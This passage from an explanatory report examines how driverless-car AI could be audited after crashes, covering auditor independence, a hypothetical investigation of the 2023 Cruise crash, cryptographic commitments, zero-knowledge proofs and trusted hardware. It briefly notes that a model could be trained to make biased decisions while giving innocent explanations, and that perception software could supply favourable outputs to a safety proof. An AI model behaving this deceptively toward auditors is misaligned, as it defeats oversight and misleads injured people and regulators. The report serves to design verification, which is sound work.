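Regulators may not have enough engineers to examine every system, so private auditors will probably do some of the work. The draft UN rules called for periodic independent audits, both internal and external, of a company's safety management. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports on a July proposal in the United States, not specific to cars, for audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced AI models.

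Confidentiality is the easier problem. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and work in a secure room at the company, on a computer with no internet connection. They can run the software and inspect its internals but can't take a copy away. Casper and colleagues recommend combining technical, physical and legal protections like these, and patent courts already use similar rooms for source code. The company will want to check the auditor's notes for secrets before the notes leave the room, which is reasonable as long as a third party settles any disagreement. Otherwise the company could remove an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret.

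Auditors also need accreditation, because if anyone can call themselves an auditor, a company can look for a lenient one. An accrediting body could test auditors' technical skills, forbid them from selling other services to the companies they audit, and withdraw accreditation from those who miss obvious faults.

The hardest problem is that an auditor who is too critical may not get hired again. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal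 limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke again is also much easier than checking an explanation of a neural network's behavior. Still, a regulator could copy the whole arrangement. Driverless-car companies would pay into a fund in proportion to the miles their cars drive, the regulator would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a few of the replays. Cruise, by contrast, chose and paid both firms that investigated its San Francisco crash.

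Public regulators that bill companies for their work can face the same pressure, as when Tesla objected to the Dutch regulator's bill. A company that pays for a review should therefore have no say in how thorough the review is.

### One crash from start to finish

No country has put all of these parts together. The table imagines the 2023 Cruise crash under a regime that did.

| Stage | What would happen | What happened in 2023 |
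| --- | --- | --- |
| Preserved log | The collision triggers the recorder, which stores labels and predicted paths as well as images | Cruise had detailed data and video of the dragging |
| Sealed copy | The car sends a copy to a public investigator the same night | NHTSA received the full video the next afternoon |
| Company's explanation | Cruise commits to a written explanation before it learns what the investigator will test | Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging |
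| Replay | The investigator reruns the car's software in a secure room at Cruise | Exponent, which Cruise hired, reviewed the recorded data |
| Published finding | The investigator publishes the cause and decides what stays secret | Cruise released a report with large redactions |

The recorder would have to keep running until someone switched the car off, because the worst part of this crash came after the impact. A fixed cutoff a few seconds after the collision might have missed some of it.

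Suppose Cruise's explanation, like Exponent's, blames the software's mistake about where the woman was and the error in the map. The investigator would first replay the crash unchanged to confirm that the simulated car also drags her, and then correct each fault in a separate run. If the car still dragged her in either corrected run, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete. The investigator would then try cases that Cruise did not know about in advance.

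The published finding would name both faults and report which changes prevented the dragging. It could leave out details that readers don't need to understand the crash, such as how differently the rear wheels had to turn before the software flagged a possible malfunction. Cruise could ask for further cuts, but the investigator would decide, as the NTSB does now.

Suppose instead that the recording ended just before the car started moving again. If Cruise could not show that the crash had damaged the recorder, the regulator would draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing data would have counted against the company. The regulator could keep the cars off the road until Cruise proved otherwise, and in a European lawsuit the court might have to presume a defect. Losing data would therefore usually be worse for a company than handing it over.

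Even under this regime, the investigator would depend on Cruise to supply the right version of the software, though the sealed recording would come directly from the car. Replaying the crash with nothing changed would reveal a wrong version only if that version behaved differently from the right one in that scene.

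## Can a company prove its explanation is correct without showing the model?

An investigator who reruns a crash in a secure room has to trust that the company supplied the right software, and everyone else has to trust the investigator. Cryptography can replace some of this trust by letting the company publish a short string of characters that ties it to one secret model, then later prove mathematically that this model produced a particular result.

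### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment works like a prediction sealed in an envelope and given to a friend, so that the friend can't read it and the writer can't change it. To commit to a model, a company can combine the weights with a secret random number, compute a hash of the result and publish the hash. The hash is a short string that changes completely if even one weight changes. Nobody can work out the weights from it, and the company can't feasibly find another model that matches it.

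*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer whose claims model has passed an audit. Without a commitment, the insurer could get approval for one model and use a different one on its customers.

Opening the envelope would reveal the model. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company prove something about the contents while the envelope stays sealed. A standard illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Anna wants to convince Ben, who is color-blind, that the colors differ, without telling him which ball is which. Ben puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. They do this 20 times. The game has the three properties that a zero-knowledge proof needs:

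- **Completeness:** If the colors differ, Anna gets every answer right and Ben is convinced.
- **Soundness:** If the colors are the same, Anna can only guess. Her chance of guessing right 20 times is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.
- **Zero knowledge:** Ben learns that the colors differ, but not which ball is red.

With a neural network, the statement might be that the committed model gives a certain pole a score of 90. The company turns the model's arithmetic into a large set of equations that all hold only if every step was done correctly. Checking these equations at random points is almost certain to expose a mistake, just as Ben's random swaps would expose a bluff. In many modern systems, the company can do this without any back-and-forth by producing one small file that anyone can check.

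### Proving that a company ran LIME correctly

Yadav and colleagues designed ExpProof for the conflict of interest between banks and applicants that worried Bordt and colleagues. A bank with a secret model could make its decisions with one model and explain them with a more innocent-looking one. It could also rerun LIME, which fits a simple model around one decision, with new random samples until it liked the answer. ExpProof prevents both:

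1. Before any applications arrive, the bank commits to its model's weights. It also commits to LIME's settings or publishes them.
2. The bank commits to a secret random number, and the applicant sends another one with the application. A hash function uses the sum of the two to generate the random variations that LIME needs, so neither side can steer them.
3. The bank runs the committed model on the application and on every variation, then fits LIME's linear model to the results.
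4. The bank sends the applicant the decision, the explanation, and a proof that it did all this correctly.

Fitting the linear model means searching for the coefficients with the smallest error (including LIME's penalty for complexity). Proving every step of that search would be slow, so ExpProof only proves that the final answer is close to the best one. For this type of problem, the bank can calculate a lower bound, a number that the error can't go below whatever the coefficients are. If l(w) is the error of the bank's coefficients, l(w*) is the smallest possible error and g is the lower bound, then

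l(w) − l(w*) ≤ l(w) − g.

For example, if the bank's explanation has an error of 10.2 and the lower bound is 10.1, its error is within 0.1 of the best possible. The applicant doesn't need to know how the bank found the explanation.

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three standard datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 inputs per person. They used small models, either random forests with five or six trees or neural networks with two layers of 16 units and fewer than 1,000 weights. LIME used 300 variations and reported the top five factors. On a server with 64 CPUs, a proof for a neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than about 13 KB.

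To avoid an empty explanation, LIME can start from the nearest application with a different decision. This raised the average proving time from 1.2 minutes to 4.9, because the bank also had to prove that it had searched properly for that application. Either time is well within a US lender's 30-day deadline.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the bank followed LIME's procedure, but not that the procedure gave a good explanation. Even the two-factor explanation of the invented pole, which wrongly implied that lidar points were irrelevant, could have come with a valid proof.

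Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent explanations, and that preventing this would take a proof about the training as well. Researchers are working on such proofs, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources they would require for language models with up to 13 billion parameters by adding up measurements of individual operations. But Luck and colleagues warn that a model can pass a cryptographically verified audit and still behave very differently on new data.

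A proof about a car's decision has two more gaps. First, unlike a loan applicant, who knows what they wrote on the application, an injured pedestrian doesn't know what the car's sensors recorded. The company could therefore prove a true statement about a doctored recording, unless a recorder had already sent a sealed copy to someone else. Second, the company could commit to one model and install another in the car, in which case the proof would be valid but about a model that wasn't driving.

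ExpProof also assumes that the model's architecture is public, meaning the number and type of its layers and how they connect. Disclosing this reveals very little about a small credit model, but a car company may have spent years developing its architecture and would probably want to show it only to a regulator.

Finally, "zero knowledge" describes the proof and not the explanation that comes with it, which can still help a rival copy the model.

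### How large a model can a company prove?

Proofs for neural networks have become much faster, but they still take far longer than running the network. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) proved one run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 64 tokens in 30.6 seconds, compared with 147.7 seconds for an earlier system. It saved time by dividing the model into 12 parts and proving them all at once, with shared commitments to ensure that each part's output was the next part's input. Running the model took 0.095 seconds, so the proof took more than 300 times as long.

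In *ZKTorch*, Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) tested a wider range of models, including one that detects objects in images. The table also includes a result from the survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). The teams used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, an image classifier | About 15 million | One image | 21 seconds | Sanjaya and colleagues |
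| GPT-2 | 117 million | 64 tokens | 31 seconds | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| Llama-3 8B, a language model | 8 billion | One token | 2.5 minutes | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| LLaMA-2-7B, a language model | 7 billion | One token | 44 minutes | Chen and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 26 million | One image, 224 × 224 pixels | 1.7 hours | Chen and colleagues |
| RetinaNet, an object detector | 34 million | One image, 800 × 800 pixels | 14.7 hours | Chen and colleagues |

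A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how long its proof takes. RetinaNet has about 200 times fewer parameters than LLaMA-2-7B, but its proof took 20 times as long. An object detector applies the same weights at thousands of positions in the image, and the proof has to cover each calculation.

RetinaNet is the closest of these models to a car's perception network, so its proving time allows a rough estimate for a car. Suppose the car has seven 1920 × 1080-pixel cameras and proving time grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The car would take in about 23 times as many pixels as the test image, so proving what it detected at a single moment would take about two weeks on the same server. Proving would have to be about 12 million times faster to keep up with ten decisions a second.

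This estimate leaves out lidar, radar, path prediction and planning, but Chen and colleagues' system is general-purpose and runs on ordinary CPUs, so a more specialized one might be much faster. *Toward Web 4.0* reports that the time to prove VGG16 fell from 88.3 seconds with an early system to 2.2 seconds with a recent one. The same 40-fold improvement would cut the estimate from two weeks to about eight hours. Still, nobody seems close to selling such proofs. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them as a product.

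A company can get a faster check if it accepts weaker guarantees and less secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to all of a model's intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The paper reports that a full proof for LLaMA-2-7B took 388 seconds. The faster check can require the company to reveal some weights, so a rival who could request many checks might collect a good part of the model.

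Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues (2026), in *Hermes' Seal*, make proofs fast enough for a moving car by proving much less. A car could prove in 8 milliseconds that it is keeping a safe distance from a stop sign, without revealing its exact speed. They suggest that it could use such a proof after a crash to show that it had kept its distance. However, the proof takes the perception software's outputs as given, and the researchers acknowledge that the software could supply favorable ones. Under the paper's detailed version of the safety rule, a car also counts as safe if its software isn't confident enough that there is a stop sign, so a car that failed to recognize the sign could still prove that it was "safe".

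### Is trusted hardware a better option?

Trusted hardware is much faster. It runs the model in a protected part of a chip. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a "small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check the signature with the chip maker's public key. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the chip hashes the weights once at startup, then signs a statement for each run that links the model, the input and the output.

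*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that this protection increased the average response time of two language models by 21 and 27 percent. On newer chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of only 1 to 3 percent in work done, although standard software settings raised this to 30 to 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, but even the worst of these slowdowns is far smaller than that of a proof that takes 300 times as long as running the model.

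The drawback is that everyone has to trust the chip maker. An attacker who obtained the key could sign false statements, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several known attacks on this kind of hardware. They suggest running the same audit on chips from different makers, so that each side can choose which signature to believe. But this also makes the model easier to steal, since a thief needs to break only one of the chips. A car company that designed its own chips would be vouching for itself unless someone else controlled the keys.

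Some zero-knowledge proofs require trust in whoever sets them up, although none require trust in a chip maker. The method in *Hermes' Seal* starts with secret numbers that someone has to generate and then delete, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Hasan and colleagues would give this job to a regulator.

Trusted hardware could also help show which model was in the car. A protected chip in the driving computer could sign a hash of the software while the car was moving. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an operator could use the signature in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed an audit.

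An investigator could use the same hardware to keep test scenes secret. The company would load its encrypted model, the investigator would load the encrypted scenes, and only the results would leave the chip. This would stop the company from tuning its software to the tests, and the investigator would never see the weights.

### Proving one decision after a crash

Explaining a crash is the most realistic use of zero-knowledge proofs for cars. A proof can take hours without slowing anything down, and the company only has to prove a few results.

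Suppose Waymo wanted to prove part of its explanation for the Phoenix pole crash. It could prove that the committed network gives the recorded pole a damage score too low for the car to avoid it, and that the score would have been high enough if the pole had been 10 cm wider. An investigator would have to compare the two inputs to check that only the pole's width had changed.

This counterfactual explanation requires proofs of only two runs of the model, while LIME with 300 variations requires at least 300. At two weeks of server time per run, the proofs would take four weeks for the counterfactual and more than 11 years for LIME.

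Waymo might not need a proof that covers its whole perception system either. If a small network scores one object at a time, a proof for that network might take seconds or minutes, as with VGG16. The proof would not cover the earlier steps that found the pole in the sensor data, but the low score is the part Waymo left unexplained.

An investigator with access to a secure room could learn more by rerunning the software than from a proof, because each run would be quick and they could try many more changes. A proof is more useful to people the company would never let into that room, such as an injured person's own expert or a regulator in another country. They could check it without having to trust the investigator.

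Companies could start using commitments now, since computing a hash takes almost no computation. A company could publish a commitment to each version of its software and map before any car uses it, and each car could log which version it is running. After a crash, the investigator would hash the software and map the company handed over and compare the result with the published commitment for the logged version. If the car's log is genuine, this would reveal whether the company had handed over the wrong version, even if that version behaved exactly like the right one in the replay.
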